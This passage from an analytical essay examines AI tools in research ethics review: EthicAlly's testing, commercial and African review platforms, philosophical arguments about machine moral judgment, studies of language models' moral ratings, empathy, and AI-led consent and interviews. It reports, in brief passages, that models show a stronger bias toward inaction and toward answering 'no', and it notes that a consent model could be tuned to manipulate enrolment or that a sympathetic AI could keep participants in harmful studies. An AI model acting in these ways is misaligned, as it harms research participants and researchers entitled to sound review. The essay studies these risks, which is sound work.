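For the first test, Grohmann had another model, ChatGPT-4o, write 25 fictional proposals, each from a brief that specified an ethical issue. Some briefs told ChatGPT to hide the issue, as if a researcher were trying to deceive a committee. EthicAlly found the intended issue in 24 of the 25. In one proposal, based on a real submission, an orthopaedic surgeon planned to interview patients on the surgeon's own ward. The consent procedure looked sound, but EthicAlly gave the study the highest risk score because patients might not feel free to refuse the doctor treating them. The issue EthicAlly missed was in a proposal to offer homeless people incentives to join the labour market. Grohmann saw this as pressure to conform to social norms, but EthicAlly at first treated the plan as harmless. Grohmann concedes that many human reviewers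 would have done the same.

The result is encouraging but is little evidence of how EthicAlly would compare with a committee. Grohmann chose the issues, and no human reviewers assessed the same proposals. The test also did not measure how often EthicAlly raised false alarms. This matters because a tool that raises many concerns is more likely to include the right one, and the report on the surgeon's study raised six issues.

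A tool like this can also make it easier to defend unusual methods. EthicAlly reviewed a proposal to study undocumented migrants hiding from the police. It accepted spoken consent because carrying a signed form could endanger participants, and it suggested checking their consent repeatedly. A committee used to clinical trials might have insisted on signatures.

Grohmann objects to training a model on one committee's decisions, because a committee with a prejudice against qualitative research would pass it on to the model. EthicAlly avoids that problem but keeps whatever biases its general model has. A dishonest researcher could also revise a proposal until the warnings stopped. EthicAlly detected all the deliberately disguised problems in the test, but those proposals had not been repeatedly revised in response to its reports. Grohmann wants tests with more sophisticated attempts to disguise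 problems.

EthicAlly includes a disclaimer advising users to consult their committee as well, but this cannot prevent people from using the tool in committee matters. One early tester, a committee member, found that its output supported a judgment that colleagues had called too strict.

### Confidentiality and the cost of local hosting

A protocol may contain unpublished ideas or a company's trade secrets, and committee minutes record what members said in private. EthicAlly sends proposals to Anthropic's servers outside the EU. Users must confirm that they have removed identifying information about participants, and Grohmann says that neither the app nor Anthropic keeps the text after the report is produced. Grohmann considers these measures insufficient for a full-scale system.

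An institution can instead download an open model and run it on its own servers, which keeps its files in-house. This also protects it against a supplier that changes or withdraws a product. Porsdam Mann and colleagues favour this option for sensitive material but say it only partly solves the confidentiality problem. A model can sometimes reproduce passages from its training data, so even a local model trained on old protocols could reveal one to a user who has no right to see it. Retrieval makes access easier to control, because the documents stay in a separate store where staff can restrict who opens them.

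An institution that hosts a model locally pays for equipment and staff instead of paying a supplier. Smaller models cost less to run but may give worse advice. In 2025, Grohmann thought that downloadable models were catching up with the best commercial ones, and expected an open version of EthicAlly to become feasible within a year or two. Meanwhile, Grohmann was personally paying the fees for each use of the commercial model.

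### Tools already in use

Several American universities offer researchers AI help before they submit ethics applications. App State, a university in North Carolina, has an AI proofreading tool for these applications and tells users that the tool does not replace official review. Northeastern University's *Leveraging AI for Easier IRB Submissions* provides instructions that researchers can give to Claude, including one for checking all their documents against the university's policies. UC Tech (2025) describes work at the University of California, San Francisco, to add an AI layer to its application system, meant to improve first submissions.

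Many other tools have little specialised preparation. In a preliminary review of 42 applications built on ChatGPT, cited by Hosseini and colleagues, Kwon and colleagues found that only four had specific training for ethics review, and one of those had been trained on just a single approved consent form. Only five of the 42 could describe what an ethics committee does, what research it reviews and what informed consent normally requires.

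Using AI to write applications can also create work for reviewers. UC Davis' *IRB News July 2026* (2026) reported an influx of applications written with language models. These could take longer to review because they contained "fluff" that did not answer the questions and were inconsistent across documents. The office asked researchers to write from their own knowledge of the study. A tool that drafts applications may introduce inconsistencies that a checking tool might catch.

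Tools for reviewers have been slower to arrive. In Kusterbeck (2025), *Ethical Controversy Over Researchers — and Soon, IRBs — Using AI Tools*, published in November, Seah said that boards were not yet using generative AI to support their reviews and predicted that commercial boards would be the first. At least one commercial board, Univo IRB (2025), had already launched an AI workflow in September that flags matters for its staff. It claimed that early adopters had cut average turnaround by up to 60%. Critics in Zhao's (2025) *Ethicists flirt with AI to review human research* worry that commercial boards, which earn money from reviews, might put efficiency first.

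EthiXPERT's model for African committees comes closer to the Chat-IRB design. It is part of RHInnO Ethics, an online review platform that more than 30 committees in 10 countries use. The model condenses trial documents, some over 1,000 pages long, into 20-page summaries and identifies key issues. It also goes well beyond screening by suggesting a decision, which reviewers can accept, change or reject. Their changes help train the model.

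Kombe estimated that AI could shorten review to between one and four weeks, from six months to a year on the platform without AI. iAfrica, a news site, also cited Kombe but reported the one to four weeks as already achieved. Neither account includes a controlled comparison or an independent check on whether faster reviews protected participants as well as slower ones.

### Poorer countries: new capacity or new dependence

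The Chat-IRB team has debated with Moodley and colleagues what such tools would mean for low- and middle-income countries. In the team's response, *Chat-IRB for LMICs*, Seah and co-authors accept that the implications may differ for committees with few resources, but see an opportunity to build those committees' capacity. They also argue that the tools could protect against ethics dumping, in which researchers take a study that would be unacceptable at home to a country with weaker oversight, and against IRB shopping, in which researchers look for a board that will approve their study.

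The capacity argument is strongest where reviewers are scarce. Many African reviewers are unpaid volunteers with full-time jobs, and Kombe once waited nine months for approval of a master's project that received a single comment. A tool that flagged a missing safeguard or an unfair choice of participants could help such a committee question a wealthy foreign sponsor. If committees used different models, the tool would be less help against shopping, since a sponsor could still look for the committee with the most lenient model.

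RHInnO's finances show how committees could come to depend on outside funding. iAfrica reports that about a dozen African committees use the platform only intermittently because they cannot afford the annual subscription once grant funding ends. European money will also fund the platform's expansion to new committees in Côte d'Ivoire, through Global Health EDCTP3's *CECABI II* project.

*From paper to platform*, a Kenyan study of digital ethics review, found that people valued the efficiency and lower costs but worried about data security, rigid software and limited training. It recommended involving the people who use such platforms in their design. An AI's advice may also fit poorly with local ideas of research ethics. Grohmann acknowledges that EthicAlly relies largely on Western ideas and that how well it handles others is untested. Training on local decisions could help, but a new committee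 has few to train on, and an older one that stops paying for a platform may lose the model its members helped to correct.

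## Whether moral reasoning can be handed to a machine

A committee might let AI advise but never decide because today's models make mistakes. That reason may be temporary, since later models may make fewer. Some philosophers have offered reasons that would apply even to a model that made no mistakes. They argue that no list of rules can capture moral judgment, that a correct verdict must also rest on the right reasons, and that people who take moral conclusions on trust don't gain moral understanding. They were writing about kindness, weapons and family decisions rather than research protocols, so their arguments need some adapting.

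### Can anyone write moral judgment down as rules?

In *Virtue and Reason* (1979), the philosopher John McDowell describes a kind person as someone who reliably notices what a situation calls for. Sometimes another person's rights matter more than sparing someone's feelings, and part of being kind is seeing which fact matters most in each case. McDowell thinks nobody can turn this ability into a set of rules. However carefully someone wrote them, there would be cases in which "a mechanical application of the rules would strike one as wrong".

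A committee could try to write a rule for recruitment, starting with a ban on shelter staff recruiting residents. Then a team proposes a hepatitis trial at a shelter where the residents trust only the shelter's own nurse, so the committee adds an exception for nurses. The next protocol relies on a nurse who also decides who gets the private rooms, and residents may feel pressure to enroll. If McDowell is right, the committee will keep finding cases that require another amendment.

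Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, turned this idea against weapons that choose their own targets. The legal scholar John Danaher summarised their reasoning in a blog post, Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015). With "machine" in place of "autonomous weapon", it goes:

1. A machine can exercise moral judgment only if moral judgment is codifiable, meaning that someone could write it down completely as a list of principles.
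2. Moral judgment is not codifiable.
3. Therefore, a machine cannot exercise moral judgment.

Purves and colleagues accept that they might be wrong. But they say that if they are right, their claims hold "in every possible world where there are minds and morality", so better engineering would not help.

Danaher doubts both premises but gives a more specific reply to the first. Programmers don't have to write the principles themselves, because a program can infer its own from a large set of sample cases. Language models are even less like a rulebook. The step-by-step instructions they run on specify which numbers to multiply and contain nothing about consent or shelters. McDowell denied that anyone could write down principles from which the right verdicts follow, but a program can produce verdicts without containing such principles.

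McDowell's account of how people learn to judge partly supports this reply. A pupil sees what to do in a few cases, hears some explanation, and can then handle new cases without ever receiving a universal formula. Training a model on past rulings looks rather similar. But McDowell thinks this teaching works only "against a background of common human nature and shared forms of life". He borrows an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein, in which someone told to keep adding 2 writes the right numbers up to 1000 and then continues with 1004 and 1008. The earlier correct answers did not guarantee that the next would be correct. People rarely surprise each other like this because they share a sense of what counts as going on in the same way. A model might agree with a committee on 300 rulings and then get the next one wrong. It has learned from a vast written record of human life but has not lived a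 human life itself, and only testing can show how far the record is enough.

Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, argues that learning from cases does not solve the problem. Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program and every input, whether that program will ever finish. Passamonti recasts moral problems as questions for an algorithm and concludes from this result, known as the halting problem, that machines that infer their principles from cases cannot reason morally as humans do. This conclusion seems too strong for ethics review. Turing's theorem rules out a method that works in every possible case, but committees don't have one either. When members can't resolve a question by the end of a meeting, they put it off to the next, and a program with a time limit could refer its unresolved questions to them.

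The Andersons' MedEthEx also learned from cases, but it derived rules from them. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* points out that the system needed one definitive answer per case, so it could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed. Language models avoid that limitation because they train on text by people who disagree, but a committee that asks one for a verdict can't tell in advance whose view it will get.

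### Right verdicts and right reasons

Suppose an AI system gave the right verdict on every protocol. Purves and colleagues have another argument about weapons that would still count against letting it decide. Adapted to research, it says:

1. Anyone who decides whether to expose other people to serious harm should act for the right moral reasons.
2. A machine cannot act for moral reasons. At best, its behaviour matches what those reasons require.
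3. Leaving such decisions to a machine is therefore wrong in one respect, even if its decisions are as good as a person's.

Purves and colleagues compare an autonomous weapon to a sociopathic soldier, who might obey all the laws of war without appreciating the moral reasons behind them. Most people would be uneasy about an army that recruited such soldiers on purpose. But Purves and colleagues think the objection to such weapons could be outweighed if machines made far fewer mistakes than soldiers.

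Danaher's post gives invented figures for such a case. A soldier with sound moral judgment picks the wrong target 20% of the time, and a machine with no moral judgment does so 5% of the time. Anyone who still prefers the soldier must accept four times as many wrongful attacks. If a committee and an AI system wrongly approved dangerous studies at those rates, choosing the committee because it had the right reasons would expose many more participants to harm.

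Philosophers also disagree about whether machines can act for reasons. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) describes two camps. One holds that a system with a sufficiently complex organisation could have the capacities that moral agency requires. The other holds that current systems only behave in accordance with reasons, because they lack consciousness, intentions or moral understanding.

Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, imagines a man named Adam whose father is in a coma. If the doctors do everything they can, the father will probably live another ten years with a reduced quality of life. If they stop, he will probably die, and his organs could save three people. Adam consults a phone app trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists, does what it suggests, and sleeps well. Sparrow expects readers to find this shallow, although they would see nothing wrong with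 using an app to work out a mortgage or taking a mechanic's word about an engine. Anyone competent could answer those questions for someone else, but Sparrow argues that Adam's decision is his own, and that he will remain responsible for it whatever the app advised.

Sparrow rejects the idea of training a moral machine on ethics textbooks or on people's answers to dilemmas. The weight of moral advice depends partly on the life and character of the person who gives it, and a machine has no life history to give its words authority. Its advice can help only as a book can, for example by offering a useful way to frame the problem.

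Adam's situation is a poor match for committee work, because the Common Rule keeps members with a conflicting interest out of the decision and one qualified member can replace another. Sparrow's argument applies better to researchers, such as the nurse in the shelter trial who must decide what to do about the man who has stopped washing. Committees already use books, so under Sparrow's view they could still take the same kind of help from a machine.

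A defender of delegation can add that people usually judge committees by their decisions rather than their motives. A board must give written reasons when it refuses a study, but nobody investigates whether a member voted out of concern for the participants or out of impatience to end the meeting. Immanuel Kant compared a shopkeeper who gives the right change out of duty with one who does so out of self-interest, and the customers of both are equally well off.

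The rule on conflicts of interest suggests that motives matter. It could mean that voting for the wrong reasons is bad in itself, but it also makes sense as a precaution, because a member who owns shares in the drug company is more likely to approve a bad trial. Kant's self-interested shopkeeper poses a similar risk, since he may start cheating when he thinks nobody will notice. So even people who care only about verdicts need to know what a system's verdicts depend on, because it may have been right so far for reasons that will fail on the next protocol.

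### Taking moral conclusions on trust

Even a perfect adviser might be bad for the people who rely on it. The philosopher Alison Hills argued along these lines in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009) and restated her view in *Moral Testimony* (Hills, 2013):

1. A good moral judge understands why an act is right or wrong and acts on those reasons.
2. Taking a moral conclusion on someone's word can give a person knowledge, but usually not this understanding.
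3. People who can judge for themselves therefore have reason not to settle moral questions by taking someone's word.

Hills describes understanding as a set of six abilities. Suppose a committee member thinks that shelter staff should not recruit residents, because residents may believe that their beds depend on saying yes. To count as understanding this, she must be able to do six things:

| Ability | Example |
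|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation | She sees the problem when a colleague mentions the beds. |
| Explain it in her own words | She can tell the researchers what is wrong with their plan. |
| Draw the conclusion from the reason | Knowing that staff assign the beds, she concludes that they should not recruit. |
| Draw a similar conclusion in a similar case | Knowing that a lecturer marks his students' exams, she concludes that he should not recruit them. |
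| Give the reason for the conclusion | Told only that staff should not recruit, she identifies the beds as the problem. |
| Give the reason in a similar case | Told only that the lecturer should not recruit his students, she thinks of the exams. |

Someone who simply accepted an AI's verdict about the shelter might be right about the shelter but miss the problem with the lecturer.

Hosseini and colleagues raise a similar concern about researchers and reviewers. An ethics application should reflect the research team's own planning and grasp of the moral issues, but researchers who have AI write it can submit it with a weaker understanding of those issues. Disclosing the use of AI does not fix this. A team might submit a good paragraph on voluntary recruitment and then ask the shelter's cook to hand out leaflets with dinner, which could pressure residents to take part. *Limitations of Computational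 Morality* quotes the philosopher Sven Nyholm's more general point that AI makes it easier to act as if one had an ability than to acquire it. Hosseini and colleagues also fear that reviewers will lose skills as they come to rely on superficial summaries and engage less with the application.

One could reply that people in research already defer to ethicists and guidelines, and that many committees work through checklists whose reasoning some members may not fully grasp. On checklists, Hosseini and colleagues answer that AI could make things worse by disconnecting people further from ethical reasoning. Their concern has some merit. A checklist may include a question about whether the payment is excessive, but the reader still has to think about what $400 means to someone with no income, whereas a language model can supply that reasoning too.

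Hills accepts that some people do better to follow good advice than to trust their own judgment. She discusses Karen Jones's example of Peter, who opposes sexism but is bad at recognising it. Jones thinks he should believe the women who point it out to him. *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (Philosophy, et cetera, 2013) adds that relying on testimony can be less than ideal without being bad. A committee of professors may be in Peter's position when it reviews a study in homeless shelters, although a former resident might advise it better than a language model would. Participants also benefit from the right safeguards whether or not the committee members understand them.

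The argument is strongest against verdicts that come without reasons. Hills has no objection to advice that people assess critically, and *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that people can gain understanding from testimony when the speaker helps them grasp the reasons. A member given only a risk score has to take the conclusion on trust, but if she reads a report that explains how residents depend on shelter staff, she has something to think through. Hosseini and colleagues suggest using AI after people have finished their review, to look for issues and arguments they have overlooked. Members would have to form their own view first.

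### How people rate a model's moral advice

Studies of general moral questions give some idea of how models judge, although none of those described here used research protocols. Several measure only what people think of the answers. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) showed 299 US adults moral evaluations by people and by GPT-4 without saying which was which. The participants rated GPT-4's higher, but the human answers came from university undergraduates. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a published response, attributes the result to the style of the language.

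Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, compared advice from GPT-4o with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the New York Times column "The Ethicist". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, with no significant difference in nuance.

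This is good evidence that people will find a model's advice persuasive, which makes Hills's concern more pressing. It is weaker evidence that the advice was right, because the raters had no correct answers to check it against and, as Sparrow notes, majorities have been badly wrong about ethics before, for example about slavery.

Models also seem to agree only partly with people's moral judgments. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a study that compared how two older OpenAI models and 940 people rated 60 situations. The models' ratings correlated closely with people's, so they mostly put the situations in a similar order. But the ratings differed clearly in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate bad acts as worse than people did, and good and neutral acts as better. Such a model might rank ten protocols sensibly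 by risk and still draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable in the wrong place.

### Inaction, wording and labels

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared several models' answers to 22 realistic dilemmas with those of a representative sample of 285 Americans. The models were more altruistic than people in dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good. They also showed a stronger omission bias, a tendency to prefer doing nothing to acting, in dilemmas that set the best overall outcome against a moral rule.

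A second, preregistered study of 490 people found the omission bias again. It also found that the models, except for GPT-4o, tended to answer "no" however the question was worded, while people did not. Cheung and colleagues conclude that the wording of a question can change a model's decision even when the physical act stays the same. In ethics review, a model with this bias might oppose the shelter trial if a member asked "Should we approve it?" and support it if she asked "Should we reject it?"

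The effect of the omission bias on research review is harder to predict. For a new protocol, doing nothing probably means withholding approval, which protects participants but may delay a useful treatment. In a trial that has started to go wrong, doing nothing could mean letting the trial continue. A committee therefore could not correct for the bias just by making the model more lenient.

Models can also react to meaningless details. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that answers could change when the labels on two options went from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgments did not hold up, because the way researchers presented the options had distorted the results.

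These results bear on whether a system will keep giving right answers. A reviewer whose verdict depends on a label is not responding to the moral facts of the case, even when the verdict happens to be correct.

### Twelve models and 25 physicians

*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 newer models, including GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, with 25 US physicians. Each case offered two medically reasonable recommendations that favoured different values. In one, a doctor had to choose between holding a psychiatric patient involuntarily to protect them from harm and respecting their wish to leave. A language model drafted the cases, and physicians rejected 60 of the 110 they reviewed, leaving 50. Each physician answered every case once, and each model answered every case ten times, at a setting that allowed its answers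 to vary.

The researchers measured disagreement with Shannon entropy. If a share p of the answers favours one option, then:

entropy = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 0 when all the answers are the same and 1 when they split evenly. Across the 50 cases, the physicians' median was 0.855, equivalent to an 18-to-7 split. For 11 of the 12 models, the median was 0, so each gave the same answer all ten times on at least half the cases. They were also no less consistent on the cases that divided the physicians most.

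The comparison is a little unfair, because it sets one model asked ten times against 25 different doctors asked once, and a single doctor asked ten times might be just as consistent. The researchers found that values varied about as much across models as across physicians. They worry that a hospital will use only one model, so that every patient gets the same value judgment on questions where doctors disagree. An ethics committee that relied on one model would face the same problem with questions like opt-out consent. The committee might not notice the problem from the model's report, since the models usually discussed values on both sides before choosing one.

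To find out what each model valued, the researchers looked at how the two options in each case differed on four values: autonomy, beneficence (acting in the patient's interest), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. An option could promote a value, violate it or do neither. The difference on each value, d, therefore ranged from −2 to 2. They then looked for the weights, w, that best explained a decision-maker's choices:

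log(p / (1 − p)) = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃ + w₄d₄

Here p is the probability of choosing the first option. A hypothetical doctor gives autonomy a weight of 1, beneficence 0.5 and the other two values 0. If an involuntary hold scores −2 on autonomy and 2 on beneficence compared with discharge, the right-hand side is −2 + 1 = −1, and the doctor would choose the hold about 27% of the time.

The researchers converted the weights into shares that add up to 100%. The physicians as a group gave autonomy 43.7%. Eight models were within the range of individual physicians. The other four, GPT 5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Sonar Pro, gave autonomy only 6.1% to 12.8%. A model that gave autonomy so little weight in research ethics might be too quick to exclude homeless adults from a trial for their own good.

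The exact shares should be read with caution. When other physicians relabelled the values in each case, the top value changed for half the models, but the ranking of models by their distance from the physicians stayed largely the same. The 25 physicians were volunteers recruited mostly through academic medical centers.

The study also tested what three models' decisions depended on. Rewording the morally important sentences in each case changed fewer than 9% of decisions, compared with 3% when the researchers ran the original text again. Reversing the moral content of those sentences changed 23%. The models were therefore responding to more than the wording. This is a better result than Oh and Demberg's, although the two studies altered different things.

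### What a test of newer models could settle

Developers have released newer models than any in these studies, and Chandak and colleagues describe their value profiles as specific to the versions they tested. A newer model may well no longer tend to say "no", which would matter more for some arguments than for others.

If a model judged well on unfamiliar cases, including ones where every obvious rule gives the wrong answer, it would be hard to argue that a machine needs a complete list of principles to do so. McDowell could still be right that no such list exists, because the model's success would not produce one. If the model failed, the cause might be a lack of suitable training rather than a limit on all machines.

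Tests can also show whether a model's verdicts change with the morally relevant facts and stay the same otherwise. Passing them would do much to answer the practical worry about the next protocol, but it would not show that the model acts for moral reasons. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that good answers to moral scenarios do not prove that a system has the understanding or concern behind human moral judgment. Purves and colleagues' objection would apply even to a model with a perfect score, because it already assumes that the machine decides as well as a person.

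Hills's argument is about people, so testing a model cannot settle it. Researchers could instead split new committee members into two equal groups for a year, one working with an AI adviser and one without. They could then take the adviser away and ask everyone to judge unfamiliar protocols and explain their verdicts.

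## Whether protecting participants requires empathy

Another objection to AI review is that software feels nothing for the people in a study. How much this matters depends on what empathy is and which parts of review need it.

### Sensing, sharing, caring and speaking for others

*Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* distinguishes three kinds of empathy. Cognitive empathy means recognising and understanding what someone else feels. Emotional empathy means sharing the feeling while knowing that it is the other person's. Motivational empathy, or compassion, means caring about the other person's welfare and being ready to act on it. According to the article, AI is likely to do well at recognising emotions, but current systems don't share people's feelings or care about their welfare.

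Ethics committees also need people with the standing to speak for those a study affects, because they belong to that group or are accountable to it. This standing is not a kind of empathy. The judgments in the shelter trial draw on these four things to different degrees.

| Judgment in the shelter trial | What it needs most |
|---|---|
| Is a placebo acceptable? | Caring, so that three months of untreated depression counts as much for a shelter resident as for anyone else |
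| Is the suicide plan good enough? | Sensing how someone in despair might answer a nurse's question, and caring enough to insist on a costly plan |
| Is $400 too much? | Sensing how the sum looks to someone with no income, and standing to say whether a lower one would be insulting |
| Who may recruit, and with what safeguards? | Sensing a resident's fear of losing a bed, and standing to say when protection becomes patronising |
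| Is it fair to recruit in shelters? | Caring about people who are not in the room, and standing to speak for those who would carry the burden |
| What should the nurse do about the man who has stopped washing? | Sensing, caring and perhaps sharing, since he may say more to someone who seems affected |

None of the committee's own judgments strictly requires members to share the residents' feelings. A member can work out that a resident would fear losing a bed without feeling afraid herself, although a member who does feel that fear may look at the plan more carefully. Caring about the residents is harder to do without, because someone who understood them perfectly but didn't care could use that understanding to design a recruitment pitch they would find hard to refuse.

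### The case that AI lacks what matters

Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather (2021), in *In principle obstacles for empathic AI*, make a similar point about psychopaths, who can be very good at reading emotions but feel no remorse. They grant that AI may become good at cognitive empathy. Their argument concerns medical care, where they describe empathy as imagining, with the help of one's own emotions, what a moment means to a particular patient. It runs roughly like this:

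1. Patients tell doctors more, follow treatment better and cope better with bad news when they sense that the doctor is following their feelings in real time and is worried for them.
2. This takes emotional resonance and an intention to help, which together direct the doctor's attention to what matters for this patient.
3. AI has neither. It can only infer from data what the patient probably feels.
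4. AI therefore cannot provide empathic care, and if it appears to, it misleads the patient.

Montemayor and colleagues conclude that empathic AI is either impossible or unethical, and that more computing power would not change this. The first step of their argument is open to question because the benefits of empathy depend on what the patient senses, and a good imitation might produce the same impression. They answer that the imitation would deceive a patient who did not know about it. They would not expect the same benefits for a patient who did know, though they say researchers need to test this. *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* objects that the argument holds AI to a stronger standard than health care normally uses. In health care, empathy usually means understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding, which AI could plausibly do.

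Montemayor and colleagues limit their argument to patient care and see great potential for AI in diagnosis and managing resources. A committee reading a protocol is more like a doctor reading a scan, because no participant is present to feel understood or ignored. Their argument therefore applies more to the nurse in the shelter trial than to the committee. *Why care resists coding* similarly objects mainly to AI that replaces contact with patients. It accepts that AI may be compatible with good care when it assists clinicians who remain answerable.

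Hosseini and colleagues extend the objection to committees, arguing that current tools cannot make ethical judgments "rooted in human empathy, cultural context, and institutional standards". They use their strongest wording, "empathetic, experience-informed human deliberation", about the committees that review research on animals, which cannot refuse or complain. They say less about which verdicts a reviewer without feelings would get wrong. Their nearest example is that AI might leave out psychological risks in a study of trauma survivors. This would be a failure to anticipate what participants would go through, and researchers can test for it by giving a model protocols for studies like this.

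### Borrowed empathy and biased empathy

Porsdam Mann and colleagues claim only that training on past human decisions may "partially" ease the worry about empathy. Suppose a committee sent a research team a letter telling it not to let shelter staff recruit participants, because one member had imagined a resident's fear of losing a bed. The letter records her conclusion, and a model trained on it could apply the same conclusion to a similar study. But no letter would cover a fear that nobody on the committee had yet imagined. If the members had felt nothing for some group of participants, the letters would reflect that too. And if relying on AI made members less sensitive over time, later models would have fewer examples of human empathy to learn from.

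A different reply is that empathy is a poor guide. The psychologist Paul Bloom has long argued against relying on it, and *In praise of empathic AI*, an article he co-wrote with Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, lists its failings. People avoid empathising with strangers, get tired of it, feel more for members of their own group, and break rules of fairness to help the person they feel for. A committee of mostly academics might find it easier to imagine a colleague's frustration at a delay than a shelter resident's 12 weeks on a placebo.

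Inzlicht and colleagues report that ChatGPT showed none of these failings, but they base this on their own conversations with it. A system that expresses sympathy equally to everyone might still make biased judgments. Their criticism of empathy also applies mainly to sharing people's feelings. A committee still has to care about participants, or it would have no reason to correct its own partiality. They also warn that AI might encourage harmful behaviour by sympathising unconditionally. An adviser that sympathised with every researcher who complained about an ethics committee would be a poor safeguard for participants.

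### How people rate compassion from AI

In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) report four experiments, with 556 participants in total, that tested whether people find AI compassionate. Participants read short first-person accounts of good and bad experiences, each with one reply by a person and one by GPT-4, and rated the compassion in both replies from 1 to 5.

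In the third experiment, the human replies came from trained volunteers on Toronto crisis lines. GPT-4's replies averaged 4.08, compared with 3.47 for the volunteers' replies. The gap was 0.83 points when participants did not know who had written each reply and 0.38 when they did. Participants preferred GPT-4's reply 74% of the time without labels and 62% with them. GPT-4's advantage was larger for bad experiences than for good ones.

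In nine studies with 6,282 people, reported in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) used AI to write every reply to the participants' own emotional situations but attributed some of the replies to humans. Participants rated the replies attributed to humans as more empathic and supportive. This effect came mainly from replies that emphasised shared feeling and care. Ratings fell if participants suspected that the supposed human had used AI. People who wanted emotional engagement consistently chose a human over AI.

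The two sets of results are compatible. People like the words that AI produces, but less so when they know or believe that AI produced them. *AI-Generated Empathy*, a review, finds the same two effects, along with a continuing preference for human empathy. Since Inzlicht and colleagues consider it dishonest to use empathic AI without telling people, the results for labelled responses are more relevant to research participants. Those results are not all unfavourable to AI, since Ovsyannikova and colleagues describe earlier work in which people felt equally heard by AI and by humans when the labels were accurate.

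Ratings like these can't show whether participants would be safe. In Ovsyannikova's experiments, the raters had not had the experiences themselves, and they judged only a few lines of text. Suppose a man in the shelter trial types that he is tired of everything. One program replies warmly that his feelings make sense and does nothing else. Another replies clumsily but alerts the nurse. Readers might well rate the warm reply higher, although the second program protects him better. A sympathetic program could also make it harder for someone to leave a study that is harming them.

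Low ratings don't settle the question either. *Do you feel like (A)I feel?* points out that a parent's empathy for a child has value whether or not the child believes in it. Similarly, a participant might dislike an AI monitor that got them help in time.

### Consent conversations led by a language model

Consent to a clinical study usually involves a written information sheet and a conversation with a researcher. Committees approve the sheet in advance but leave most of the conversation to the researcher. Allen, Schaefer and colleagues (2024), in *Augmenting research consent*, consider whether a language model could take over either part. At the time, they knew of no prototype that had done so for research. A model could answer questions at any hour, translate, and ask people to explain the study back to check that they had understood it. Allen and colleagues set out five options:

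| Option | Information sheet | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Supplement | Participants still get the sheet, and can ask the model about it | A researcher holds it |
| Replace the sheet | The model gives the information interactively | A researcher holds it |
| Replace the conversation | Participants still get the sheet | The model holds it |
| Replace both | The model gives the information interactively | The model holds it |
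| Hybrid | Participants choose the usual sheet, the model or both | A researcher meets everyone first, and participants then choose a researcher, the model or both |

They recommend the hybrid. After the conversation, the model would write a personal information sheet for the participant and a report for the researcher flagging signs of confusion or hesitation. The committee would approve a basic script beforehand and check a random sample of transcripts. This option gives participants the most choice but also creates the most work for researchers and committees.

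Allen and colleagues worry that a language model will miss non-verbal cues. A resident might type "yes, that's fine" while the shelter manager stands behind him, and the transcript would look like free consent. In the hybrid, a researcher meets the participant, but before the participant has learned the details of the study. A second meeting at the end is optional, and people who are confused or afraid to refuse may be the least likely to ask for one. For the shelter trial, a committee could require the second meeting and have it take place away from the shelter. Allen and colleagues also assume that the participant is a competent adult, which someone would have to check in a study of severe depression.

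Another risk is manipulation, since a drug company could tune the model to raise enrolment. Some critics want an immediate ban on using language models for consent. Allen and colleagues reply that human researchers also persuade people, usually with no record of what they said, whereas someone could check a model's transcripts. They propose that a model should be no more and no less persuasive than a human researcher, but admit that this would be hard to measure.

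### Whether an AI interviewer would notice distress

AI could also interview participants during a study, and it would then need to notice when someone was in trouble. There is little direct evidence on whether it can. *The AI interviewer* reports that the field lacks a reusable framework for judging whether an AI interviewer's follow-up questions are empathic and warranted. Studies of ordinary interviews give some indirect evidence.

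Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When the Interviewer Is a Bot*, had a voice system interview 15 university students about their use of AI tools. Of the system's 428 turns, 27.1% only acknowledged what the student had said, while 4.9% asked for more detail or an example. In 28.7% of the turns that contained a question, it asked several at once, despite instructions to ask one at a time. Students often answered only the first. They felt less social pressure than with a person but gave shallower answers. The researchers could not step in during an interview.

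The topic was harmless and the model dated from mid-2025, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current systems. The shortage of follow-up questions would matter more in a study of depression. Montemayor and colleagues cite research showing that patients often give only a hint at first, such as saying anxiously that a headache keeps coming back, and explain only if the doctor seems to notice. An interviewer that replied "thank you for sharing that" and moved to the next question would not get an explanation from these patients.

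Tone of voice is another problem. Tirumala, Jain and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* that the AI interviewers they reviewed first turned speech into text, so the language model had to guess the speaker's mood from the words alone. "I'm fine" looks the same on the page however someone says it. Newer models that process sound directly, including the one Zhang and colleagues used, could in principle pick up more. But the man in the shelter trial gave normal answers, and the nurse noticed a change in how he looked and smelled, which audio would not capture.

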